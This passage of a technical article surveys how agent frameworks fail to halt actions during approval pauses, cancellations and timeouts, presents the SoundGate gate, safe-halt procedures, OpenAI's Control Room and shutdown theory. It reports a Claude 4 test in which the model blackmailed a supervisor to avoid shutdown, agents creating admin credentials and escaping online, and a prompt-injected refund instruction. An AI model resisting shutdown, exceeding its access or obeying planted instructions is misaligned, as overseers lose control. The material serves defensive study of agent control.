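2. At 10:00, the user approves the contract.
3. The framework restarts the step, which pays the deposit again.
4. The step reaches the approval request, receives the user's answer and signs the contract.

The two deposits total €800, so the €1,000 daily cap in rule 2 doesn't prevent the mistake. Both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated effects in this way. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK did not, because they keep a record of completed work.

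In its documentation, LangChain tells developers to wrap side effects in *tasks*, whose results the framework saves and reuses when a run resumes. This works only if developers remember to do it. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Anthony asked whether a step can detect that it is resuming, so that it could skip what it has already done. The reply was that steps cannot currently do this.

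Saved results can also go missing in a crash. LangChain describes a "sync" mode in which LangGraph saves its progress before each new step starts. Khan reported that a crash during saving could still make LangGraph repeat an effect in this mode, because it did not write a task's results and the next checkpoint in a fixed order. The same crash led to a repeated effect on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the problem, and contributors have proposed fixes.

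A more basic difficulty is that a program that crashes just after contacting the bank may have no record of whether the payment went through. The documentation for AWS's workflow service describes two settings for handling such interruptions. Under *at-least-once* execution, the service runs an interrupted step again and may pay twice. With *at-most-once* execution, it doesn't rerun the interrupted attempt, so the payment may never happen. AWS recommends at-most-once for charging a card, but warns that the step can still run again if the developer has also set the service to retry failures.

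### Finishing after a cancellation or timeout

The last two failures have a common cause, which is that a framework can stop waiting for a tool without stopping the tool. In this example, the bank's server is slow:

| Time | The user cancels the run | The run has a ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The payment tool starts | The payment tool starts |
| 3 s | The user cancels, and the framework reports that the run has stopped | The tool is still working |
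| 10 s | The tool is still working | The framework reports a timeout |
| 12 s | The payment goes through | The payment goes through |

If the user cancelled because of a suspicious invoice, the report at three seconds gives false reassurance. A false timeout may do more damage, because an agent that treats the payment as failed may retry it and pay twice.

Python can interrupt a tool written as a *coroutine*, a function that regularly hands back control while it waits, but it has no comparable way to interrupt an ordinary function running on a separate thread. In Khan's tests, all five Python frameworks let a tool on such a thread finish after cancellation. The three also tested with coroutines stopped them correctly. In JavaScript, even the equivalent of a coroutine kept running after cancellation. Whether the cancel command works can therefore depend on how the tool is written, which the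 person cancelling cannot see.

The full results are as follows:

| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats on resume | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | Yes |
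| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the action |

OpenAI's Agents SDK avoids the timeout failure partly by rejecting time limits on tools it can't interrupt, which seems better than accepting a limit that doesn't work. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.

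Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that people often recommend for this kind of problem. Temporal didn't repeat a completed action, even when he forced it to replay the run's whole history. The other failures still occurred, though Temporal isn't documented as preventing them. A cancelled tool stopped only if it had been sending Temporal regular signals, through which it could receive the cancellation.

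Other designs have similar limits. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, passes cancellation signals only to tools that support them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 requirements for agent software and checks Joshi's own program against them. The program failed the requirement on stopping, although it had passed a test of the requirement's main point, that no new tool or model request starts after a stop. Joshi also describes a case in which a connection drops halfway through a model's response. A command from the abandoned response can keep running under an identifier that the model never receives, so the agent gets no indication that the command exists.

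### How often models trigger the first failure

When an agent's model chooses the steps, an action can still run during a pause only if the model proposes several calls at once. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they proposed a consequential action together with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it proposed the action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

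He then connected live models to a real LangGraph workflow for three tasks that often led to parallel calls. The workflow had an approval step on one branch and the consequential action on another.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

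Whenever a model proposed the calls together, the action took effect during the pause. Khan accepts that his earlier tests made this close to certain. The total therefore mainly measures how often these models make parallel calls when the tasks encourage it and the workflow misplaces the approval step. It does not estimate how often deployed agents fail.

On more natural tasks, the models usually proposed consequential actions one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude used tools on the customer-service benchmark τ-Bench. Both often looked up several things in parallel, but none of the 71 responses that contained a consequential action also contained a lookup. GPT-4o proposed two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such responses, and Claude did so in none of its 19.

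How often a model proposes several changes at once seems to depend heavily on the task. Khan also wrote five tasks that each required two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team. GPT-4o proposed both changes at once in all 500 runs. Paying a plumber and sending an email is such a task, so the invoice assistant could be more exposed than a customer-service agent. Newer models may behave differently.

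An attacker can also cause this failure deliberately. Khan put an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and ran four models on it 100 times each. GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside lookups 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini never. All 121 refunds took effect during the approval pause.

There is less evidence from real users. Khan found 13 public reports, mostly about LangGraph, of related problems such as work being repeated on resume and runs continuing after cancellation. None describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Users may not notice when this happens, but the reports don't show that it has happened outside Khan's tests.

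### Fixes within the frameworks

Khan argues that a framework has three options when branches run in parallel and an approval step stops only its own branch. It can make the other branches' effects wait for the decision, which loses some of the speed of running in parallel. It can let those effects go ahead without waiting, as the tested frameworks do. Or it can send every effect to a separate component that knows which decisions are still pending.

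The first option can be very simple when a model chooses the steps. τ-Bench's own agent keeps only the first call in each response. This slows some tasks, and it doesn't help if the developer divided the workflow into branches.

According to LangChain's *LangGraph v0.4*, developers using LangGraph can now answer several pending approval requests together, each under its own identifier. Khan reports that the project later merged a partial fix for single requests and closed three related bugs in January 2026. As of July, an issue that a maintainer filed about several requests in one step was still open. These changes help match each answer to the right request, but they don't hold back parallel actions that have no approval request.

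Parallel approvals can also fail in the opposite direction. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that, when several requests were pending, version 2.14.0 of Google's Agent Development Kit could lose an action the user had approved. Khan's four conditions permit this because they only specify what must not happen.

### How SoundGate works

Khan's own solution is SoundGate, a gate that runs as a separate process outside the framework. A short piece of code around each tool, the *wrapper*, asks SoundGate for permission before the tool acts. The request contains an identifier for the run, a key that names the action, and a flag for whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

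1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action. This rule is called a *fence*.
2. If SoundGate has already released an action with the same run and key, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The wrapper performs the action only after a release. In the example of the repeated deposit, the restarted step submits the same key again and SoundGate refuses the second payment. In the cancellation example, the fence stops the payment if the tool requests permission after the user cancels. In Khan's 1,200 runs with live models, no consequential action that had to pass through SoundGate took effect during a pause.

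SoundGate holds individual actions and doesn't pause the run. In the plumber example, it would release the email immediately unless the developer had marked emails as needing approval, so the first condition is met only for actions marked this way. Part of SoundGate's advantage over Khan's LangGraph workflow comes from attaching approval to the action. A developer can also do this in LangGraph by placing the approval step correctly.

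#### Choosing keys

Suppressing duplicates depends on giving the same action the same key each time. Khan suggests a meaningful name, such as `pay:invoice-1042`, or a hash of the tool's arguments. A hash would treat two genuine €50 payments to one supplier as duplicates if their arguments were identical. It would also miss a duplicate if the model worded the payment reference differently on its second attempt. Identifiers from the framework work only if they stay the same after a resume.

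Keys apply within a single run. If the user mistakenly asks for the same payment in two runs, SoundGate releases both, so something else, such as the bank, has to prevent the duplicate.

SoundGate records a release before the tool acts. If the tool crashes after that record but before making a payment, SoundGate rejects the next attempt as a duplicate and the payment never happens. This is at-most-once execution, which suits payments better than at-least-once execution, which can pay twice, but someone still has to check for payments that were never made.

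#### What the fence leaves open

The fourth condition has a similar gap. If SoundGate releases a payment and the user cancels a moment later, the payment can still reach the bank after the cancellation. Khan says SoundGate can't recall an action after releasing it. The fence guarantees that SoundGate releases nothing new from a cancelled run, which is slightly weaker than guaranteeing that nothing more takes effect.

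### What Khan proved and what he tested

Khan checked SoundGate's decision rules in several ways, some of which apply to a mathematical model and others to the running program:

| What he checked | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model that handles one request at a time | Machine-checked proof | No errors |
| A model with any number of runs and keys | Machine-checked proof | All 68 proof obligations met |
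| The same model with up to four runs and three keys | Model checker that explores every order of events | No violation in 74.8 million states |
| The running code with two competing threads | Exhaustive check of three small scenarios | No failures |
| Whether the running code matches the model | 12 million random operations on both | No differences |
| The running server's response to malformed messages | 180,000 test messages | No message caused a release |

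The proofs cover the model, and only tests and small exhaustive checks connect the model to the code. Unlike seL4's developers, Khan doesn't claim a proof that the code follows the model. The compiler, the standard library, the network connection and the operating system remain in the trusted computing base.

The checks still exposed two errors, which Khan fixed. Random tests showed that an early version could release a held action twice, and model checking showed that rejecting an already released action produced contradictory records.

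### Cost and complete mediation

To measure the delay, Khan ran 20 τ-Bench episodes with SoundGate and 20 without it. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent made through it, taking a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change, which is negligible in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Approvals were automatic, so the measurement excludes the time a person would need to approve each change.

SoundGate loses its decisions in a crash unless it is set to write them to disk before replying. With this setting, a typical reply took 7 to 11 milliseconds. If SoundGate is unreachable, the wrapper blocks the action, so the system fails closed.

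The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but the developer has to put it around every tool with side effects. SoundGate's guarantees all assume complete mediation, and a tool the developer forgets to wrap can act without permission. Khan therefore also tested ways to make the operating system block every network connection except the one to SoundGate, so that an unwrapped tool produces an error instead of an unauthorised action.

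Under this arrangement, a payment tool can reach only SoundGate, so it can't reach the bank even after a release. Khan's tests under these restrictions used scripted agents that needed no outside service. A real deployment would presumably need a program outside the sandbox to make the approved connection. The proxy that holds an agent's credentials would be a natural place for that program.

Khan designed SoundGate for operators with trustworthy tools. The wrapper supplies both the key and the approval flag, so an adversarial agent that could rewrite the wrapper could mark a payment as needing no approval or invent a new key for each attempt. To prevent this, the wrapper has to run where the agent can't change it. Khan's tests don't address why an agent might resist a stop.

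### Effects beyond the cancelled run

A fence also doesn't cover other agents that have already used the cancelled agent's output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), which describes another system with that name, examines this problem. In one test, a planning agent gave a household assistant a faulty schedule, and an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began using it. Blocking the schedule at its source had no effect by then, and the assistant sent 13 more faulty commands to a lamp. Stopping every agent that had read the schedule prevented all 13, while an unrelated agent kept working. The operator needs a record of which agents read what to do this.

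Some actions also take effect in stages. A hotel may reserve money on a card and collect it later. SoundGate treats these as two actions, so if the user approves the first and rejects the second, the reservation stays on the card until someone reverses it.

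## Bringing a running agent to a safe halt

A reservation left on a hotel guest's card is one of many things that can outlast an agent. Suppose the user of the invoice assistant notices something odd at 14:00 and ends the assistant's process. By then:

- The bank has received a €400 payment, which it will complete at 14:01.
- The assistant's mailbox token remains valid until midnight.
- A second agent, which the assistant started to chase late refunds, is still writing to suppliers.
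- A scheduled job will pay the rent on the first of the month.
- The assistant has moved €5,000 out of a savings account to pay a tax bill, but hasn't paid the bill.

Ending the process changes none of this. An agent may also leave things on machines the operator doesn't own. OpenAI says that in the UK AI Security Institute's July evaluation, a model used real outside accounts to put a server on the public internet. Ending the model's process would not have removed that server.

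### An ordered procedure

A halt has to deal with each of these leftovers, and each step depends on different things working:

| Step | What it guarantees | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the gate to the agent and every agent it started | The gate releases no new actions | Complete mediation, and a full list of child agents |
| 2. Block further model output for all of them | The model proposes nothing new | Every copy of the model needs permission from the same service |
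| 3. Revoke their credentials, replace any keys they could have read and end open sessions | Services refuse new requests, including requests that bypass the gate | Services check for revocation |
| 4. Freeze the sandboxes, save the logs and cancel scheduled jobs | Nothing the agents left behind acts later | A full list of machines and schedulers |
| 5. Find out what happened to every action already released | Each action is known to have succeeded or failed, or is marked as unresolved | Accurate records at the bank and other services |
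| 6. Finish or reverse half-done work | The system reaches a safe state | A tested recovery program, or a person who knows the system |

Closing the gate comes first because it takes one command and the operator can reverse it. If the alarm is false, this delays the agent by a few minutes. Repairs come last because an agent that can still act may redo a payment while somebody is reversing it. The recovery program needs its own credentials because the agent's credentials no longer work.

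Revoking passwords and tokens isn't enough if the agent has seen a key that can create new ones. The operator has to replace that key too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which agents left such a key behind and a model in a separate test used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

Some products combine several of these steps. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it. This can be true only for services that check with MuleSoft's product before accepting a credential.

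### Safe states and harmful stops

A *safe state* is one in which a halted system does no further harm and people can inspect or resume it. Stopping a system at an arbitrary moment may not leave it in a safe state.

Suppose an agent is converting the amounts in a database of a million invoices from euros to cents, and the operator halts it after 400,000. A converted invoice for €50 now contains 5,000. If the payment program still reads the amounts as euros, it will pay €5,000 on that invoice. If it already reads them as cents, it will pay 50 cents on every €50 invoice that the agent hadn't reached. Halting the agent and leaving the database in service is therefore worse than letting the migration finish.

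The safe state here is one in which no program reads the amounts until a recovery program has either converted the remaining invoices or changed the first 400,000 back. The recovery program needs a record of which invoices the agent converted, because an amount recorded as 5,000 could be either €50 or €5,000.

A better design makes every stopping point in the migration safe. The agent can write the cents into a new column while the payment program keeps reading the old one. New invoices go into both columns. Once the new column is complete and somebody has checked it, a single change switches the payment program to it. A halt before the switch leaves an unfinished column that nobody uses. Alternatively, the agent can run the whole migration as one database transaction, which the database reverses automatically if the connection drops. For a million invoices, though, running or reversing that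 transaction might block other users for a long time.

Stopping an agent is also harmful when somebody depends on its continuous work, such as controlling the cooling in a data centre. The operator then needs something to take over.

### Authority that expires

Closing a gate or revoking a token works only if somebody sends a command and the command arrives. A *lease* instead gives the agent authority for L minutes, and a controller that the agent can't influence renews it at regular intervals. If the controller crashes, loses its connection or withholds the renewal, the authority expires without any message.

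A simple bound limits what the agent can do after the last renewal. Suppose the controller issues that renewal at minute 0, so that it expires at minute L. The service that checks it may have a slow clock. If clocks differ by at most d minutes, the service stops accepting the authority by minute L + d at the latest. An agent that makes at most r calls a minute can therefore start at most

r(L + d)

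new calls after the last renewal. Calls already in flight come on top.

If an agent has a five-minute lease, the clocks differ by at most half a minute, and the agent makes four calls a minute, it can make at most 4 × 5.5 = 22 calls before it halts. If people instead take 150 minutes to halt the same agent, it can make 4 × 150 = 600. The call rate is illustrative, but the ratio between the two totals is the same at any rate.

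The bound depends on conditions that an adversarial agent would test. The gate has to enforce the rate, because an agent that usually makes four calls a minute may be able to make four hundred. Services have to check the lease at every call, not only when a connection opens. The agent must not have a key that lets it issue leases to itself. Even if these conditions hold, limiting the number of calls does not limit the harm, since one call can start a program that runs for hours or delete a whole database.

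The most important condition is that renewals stop. The alert itself has to suspend them to reduce the number of calls from 600 to 22, because a controller that keeps renewing until a person tells it to stop gives no protection while that person is deciding.

Short leases also cause interruptions. If the controller renews a five-minute lease every minute, agents can keep working through an outage of almost four minutes. With a one-minute lease, nearly any outage would stop every agent, possibly halfway through a migration. An agent should therefore begin a step only if it expects to finish before its lease expires, and a recovery program with separate authority should be ready in case the lease expires first.

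### Handing over to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, pairs a capable but unverifiable controller with a simple, verifiable one. A small switch monitors the system's condition and transfers control from the capable controller to the simple one when waiting longer might make recovery impossible. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example because its backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

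Suppose an agent runs the pump that fills a water tank 200 cm deep. The water can rise by at most 2 cm a minute, the switch checks the level once a minute, and the simple controller needs up to three minutes to shut off the pump. In the worst case, the water rises for one minute before the next check and for three more during the shutdown, which adds 8 cm. The tank therefore never overflows if the switch hands control to the simple controller whenever a check finds the level above 192 cm.

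This argument holds however the agent behaves, even if it is adversarial, as long as it can't tamper with the sensor, the switch or the simple controller, and the water can't rise faster than 2 cm a minute. The PC2 checker's control step applies much the same idea to a budget by shutting down rented computers while there is still money to pay for the shutdown.

Many tasks for software agents have no adequate simple controller. A short program can shut off a pump, but it can't negotiate with a supplier. The fallback for the invoice assistant could be a program that pays only fixed monthly bills, which would prevent some late fees but leave most of the work waiting for the user.

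### Staging and compensation

In *staged execution*, the agent prepares its actions without letting them take effect. It edits a copy of the files, saves emails as drafts and queues payments in a batch. A separate program commits the work after a check. If the operator halts the agent before the commit, the recovery program only has to discard the staged work. Like edit automata, staging doesn't work when the agent needs an action's result before it can continue.

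A commit can be interrupted halfway. The usual way to commit changes across two databases is *two-phase commit*. A coordinator first checks that each database can make its change, and sends the instruction to commit only if both confirm. A database that has confirmed can't safely back out of the change on its own, so if the coordinator stops at this point, the database may have to keep its records locked until the coordinator recovers. A halt procedure should therefore stop the agent but leave the coordinator running.

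Some tasks can't hold all their changes for a single commit at the end. Booking a trip, for example, may require a flight, then a hotel, then a car, each from a different company. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas* for such sequences in 1987. Each step has a *compensating action* that reverses it as far as possible. If a halt comes after the hotel booking, a recovery program cancels the hotel and then the flight. The saga ends either when every step is complete or when the program has compensated for every step that took place.

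Compensating for an action is weaker than undoing it. The airline may keep a fee after a cancellation, and a supplier who receives a correction has still seen the first email. A cancellation may also fail and need another attempt, so it must be safe to repeat. Someone other than the agent should write the compensating actions, because an adversarial agent could save a harmful one for the recovery program to carry out.

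### The incident of 20 September 2026

None of these mechanisms helps until something triggers it. After its first forbidden action, an agent stays active for as long as it takes to detect the problem, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. OpenAI's report on a September incident gives enough detail to separate some of these delays.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times from OpenAI's report on the agent that reached a public chatbot from a training run. An alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, so the agent kept running for roughly 147 minutes after the employee acknowledged it.

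OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. It did not, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to the passage of the report in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. An automatic stop that fails silently can be worse than none, because staff who rely on it may assume a run is allowed to continue because it is still going.

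SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes an OpenAI rule from August under which serious alerts page the security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule covered the September alert, staff should have paused the run two hours earlier than they did. But the rule depended on somebody acting at the deadline. If the run had paused automatically after 30 minutes unless somebody intervened, the confusion would have mattered much less.

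Afterwards, OpenAI stopped all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would never resume training this model. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes two conditions for restarting the rest: OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and then do more adversarial testing. A halt procedure should include conditions like these, so that an agent isn't restarted just because there is pressure to get back to work.

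### OpenAI's Control Room

According to Axios, OpenAI says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In November, OpenAI announced a system for carrying out such shutdowns. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses Control Room to stop running jobs. Control Room gives each job an identifier, which the job sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, whenever it needs model output. The engine then checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. To stop a job, a monitor or a researcher has Control Room mark it as terminated, and the engine then refuses its requests. OpenAI put the check in the engine because research code changes constantly and many teams write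 it, while only a few pieces of code run the models.

Model output can continue for up to 35 seconds after an instruction to stop, because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. Each stored permission is in effect a lease for that time, so an agent making four calls a minute could make two or three more. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models in November and would soon apply to other research. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. Failing closed suits research because a training run can usually resume from saved progress, but it would be much less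 suitable for a hospital that depends on a model's output.

| Stage | On 20 September | Under the newer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | About 12 minutes | Depends on the monitor |
| Decide | Most of the next 150 minutes | At most 30 minutes if people follow the August rule, or almost nothing if the monitor orders the stop |
| Take effect | Not reported separately | At most 35 seconds |

At four calls a minute, an agent could make about 650 calls between its first forbidden action and a halt like the one in September. With the 30-minute rule and Control Room but the same detection time, it could make about 170. If the monitor ordered the stop itself, it could make about 50. Eliminating the 35 seconds would prevent only two or three calls, so OpenAI would gain much more from faster detection and decisions.

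OpenAI may find it harder to speed up decisions than software. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI's responders investigated an alert in June and concluded there was no need to stop. A monitor that stops jobs automatically avoids such misjudgements but can also interrupt legitimate work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room, how many false alarms led to a stop, or any independent test of its speed.

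Monitoring may also miss an attack entirely, in which case the speed of the switch makes no difference. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its own uses about 20% as much as the model activity it covers.

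Control Room's guarantee covers the second step of the halt procedure. As CIOL points out, the job's process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A script the agent wrote earlier could presumably go on sending requests with any credentials it holds, so the operator still has to close the other paths.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a safe halt. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that human overseers can, where appropriate and proportionate, bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 15 requires the same systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Neither article sets a time limit for the halt.

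The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A private user's invoice assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

The United States has no comparable federal duty, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create one. Under it, the Secretary of Homeland Security would require companies to be able to stop a model's output, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order any of these. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the government would verify. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order. Fines could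 reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

The bill would also have the Secretary consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to take into account that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. However, the bill doesn't require companies to revoke an agent's credentials or repair half-finished work, so a company could have every required ability and an agent's effects could still continue after it is stopped.

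The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the September incident, because the agent was still in training.

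Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. On 26 November, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in such rules but considers the timing of any law uncertain. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a Senate bill that would leave the switch with the companies. Stan reports that a California executive order of 18 September directs officials to work towards such a switch for the most advanced models and to test it regularly.

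### Copies of a model

All these duties assume that somebody controls the machines the model runs on. A model's *weights* are a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Control Room can refuse requests to OpenAI's own engines, but a thief with a copy of the weights would run the model on other engines. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can stop its own service but not the copies others have made. Even without a leak, as Stan notes, large models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep working when parts fail, and a company may not control them all.

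The Act mentions how developers make weights available only as a factor for the Secretary to consider when updating its definitions. A company that publishes its weights may also fall outside the bill if it earns little from hosting the model itself. The EU's rules could still apply to a business that builds a high-risk system on published weights, but they provide no way to halt a copy whose owner ignores the law.

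Controls outside the model still work on copies. If the bank revokes a token, it refuses every agent that presents the token, whichever copy of the weights the agent runs on. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed applying the lease idea to hardware, with chips that run only while they have a valid licence. According to Axios, the think tank says existing versions of this technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all of the most advanced ones include the mechanism. Chips already in use without the mechanism would keep running.

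## Whether an agent has reason to accept shutdown

A revoked token or an expired lease stops an agent regardless of its goal. But people decide when to use these controls, and an agent may be able to influence those people. Suppose an agent chooses the actions it expects to maximise the number of invoices it processes. It will finish 40 today if it keeps running, but only 10 if somebody stops it at noon. Anything that makes the stop less likely raises its expected total, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

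*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent with almost any goal has reason to resist shutdown. A capable agent might disable its shutdown code, manipulate its operators into not using it, or build other agents that have no shutdown control. An external stop gate protects against disabled shutdown code, but it doesn't help if the operators never use it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

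Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it even as it changes or creates new agents. They study shutdown as a small test case.

Thorstad objects that a reason to resist shutdown may not be decisive. An agent can have many goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the benefit of continuing to run. The argument from goals therefore needs further assumptions about what the agent values and how much.

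### Utility indifference

Designers can reward an agent for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but the right size for the reward is hard to choose. If the agent expects 40 points from continuing and 10 from shutting down, it gains by preventing the press. If shutting down earns 100 points instead, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose.

Soares and colleagues examine *utility indifference*, a technique from Stuart Armstrong that adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same total either way. In their model, the agent takes an action *a*, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Without a press, it receives its normal score *U*ₙ. After a press, it receives a score *U*ₛ for shutting down properly, plus a correction:

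*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

E is the expected value. With the figures above, the correction is 40 − 10 = 30, so both cases are worth 40. The correction depends only on the first action, so it can't affect which second action scores best after a press, and the agent shuts down. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't accept any loss in its normal score just to change the probability of a press.

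However, the agent also won't accept any loss to keep its shutdown control working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the code that stops the machines would raise its normal score from 40 to 41. If somebody then presses the button, the machines keep running and the shutdown score falls from 10 to −1,000. The correction rises to 1,041, so the agent still expects 41 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it leaves out the code because 41 is more than 40.

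The agent may also try to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build a device that presses its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same score after a press, so building the device looks twice as good as watching the coin. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expectation might solve this problem, but they consider the loss of shutdown controls in new systems harder to fix.

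### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns from experience could learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. If each trip takes as long as sorting a box, outdoor work averages 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner values the outdoor work more.

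Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's own choices. If someone presses the button at step *t*, the agent follows the interruption's instructions with probability θₜ and otherwise makes its own choice. A learning method is *safely interruptible* if, for every pattern of interruptions, θₜ can rise towards 1 while the agent's own choices approach those that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

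A small detail can determine whether a method meets this condition. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. After a step with reward *r*, it moves its estimate towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ ranges over the possible next actions, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. It uses the value of the best next action even if an interruption forces a different one, so interruptions don't lower the estimate. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the next action the agent takes, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, but that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

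The guarantee applies in the limit of endless learning, and the proofs for these two methods assume a finite environment in which the agent can always return to any earlier situation. An agent that sends an email breaks this assumption, because it can't undo that. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. There, θₜ is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), so a press at the millionth step would still have about a 7% chance of having no immediate effect.

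"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible, including policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Reinforcement learning for language models generally uses methods of this type. The paper also leaves open how to handle scheduled interruptions, where the agent should prepare for the stop. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to finish a database migration before a planned halt.

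### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues assume that the agent's goal is fixed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an agent that tries to maximise what a person values but is unsure what that is. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −10:

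| Agent's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
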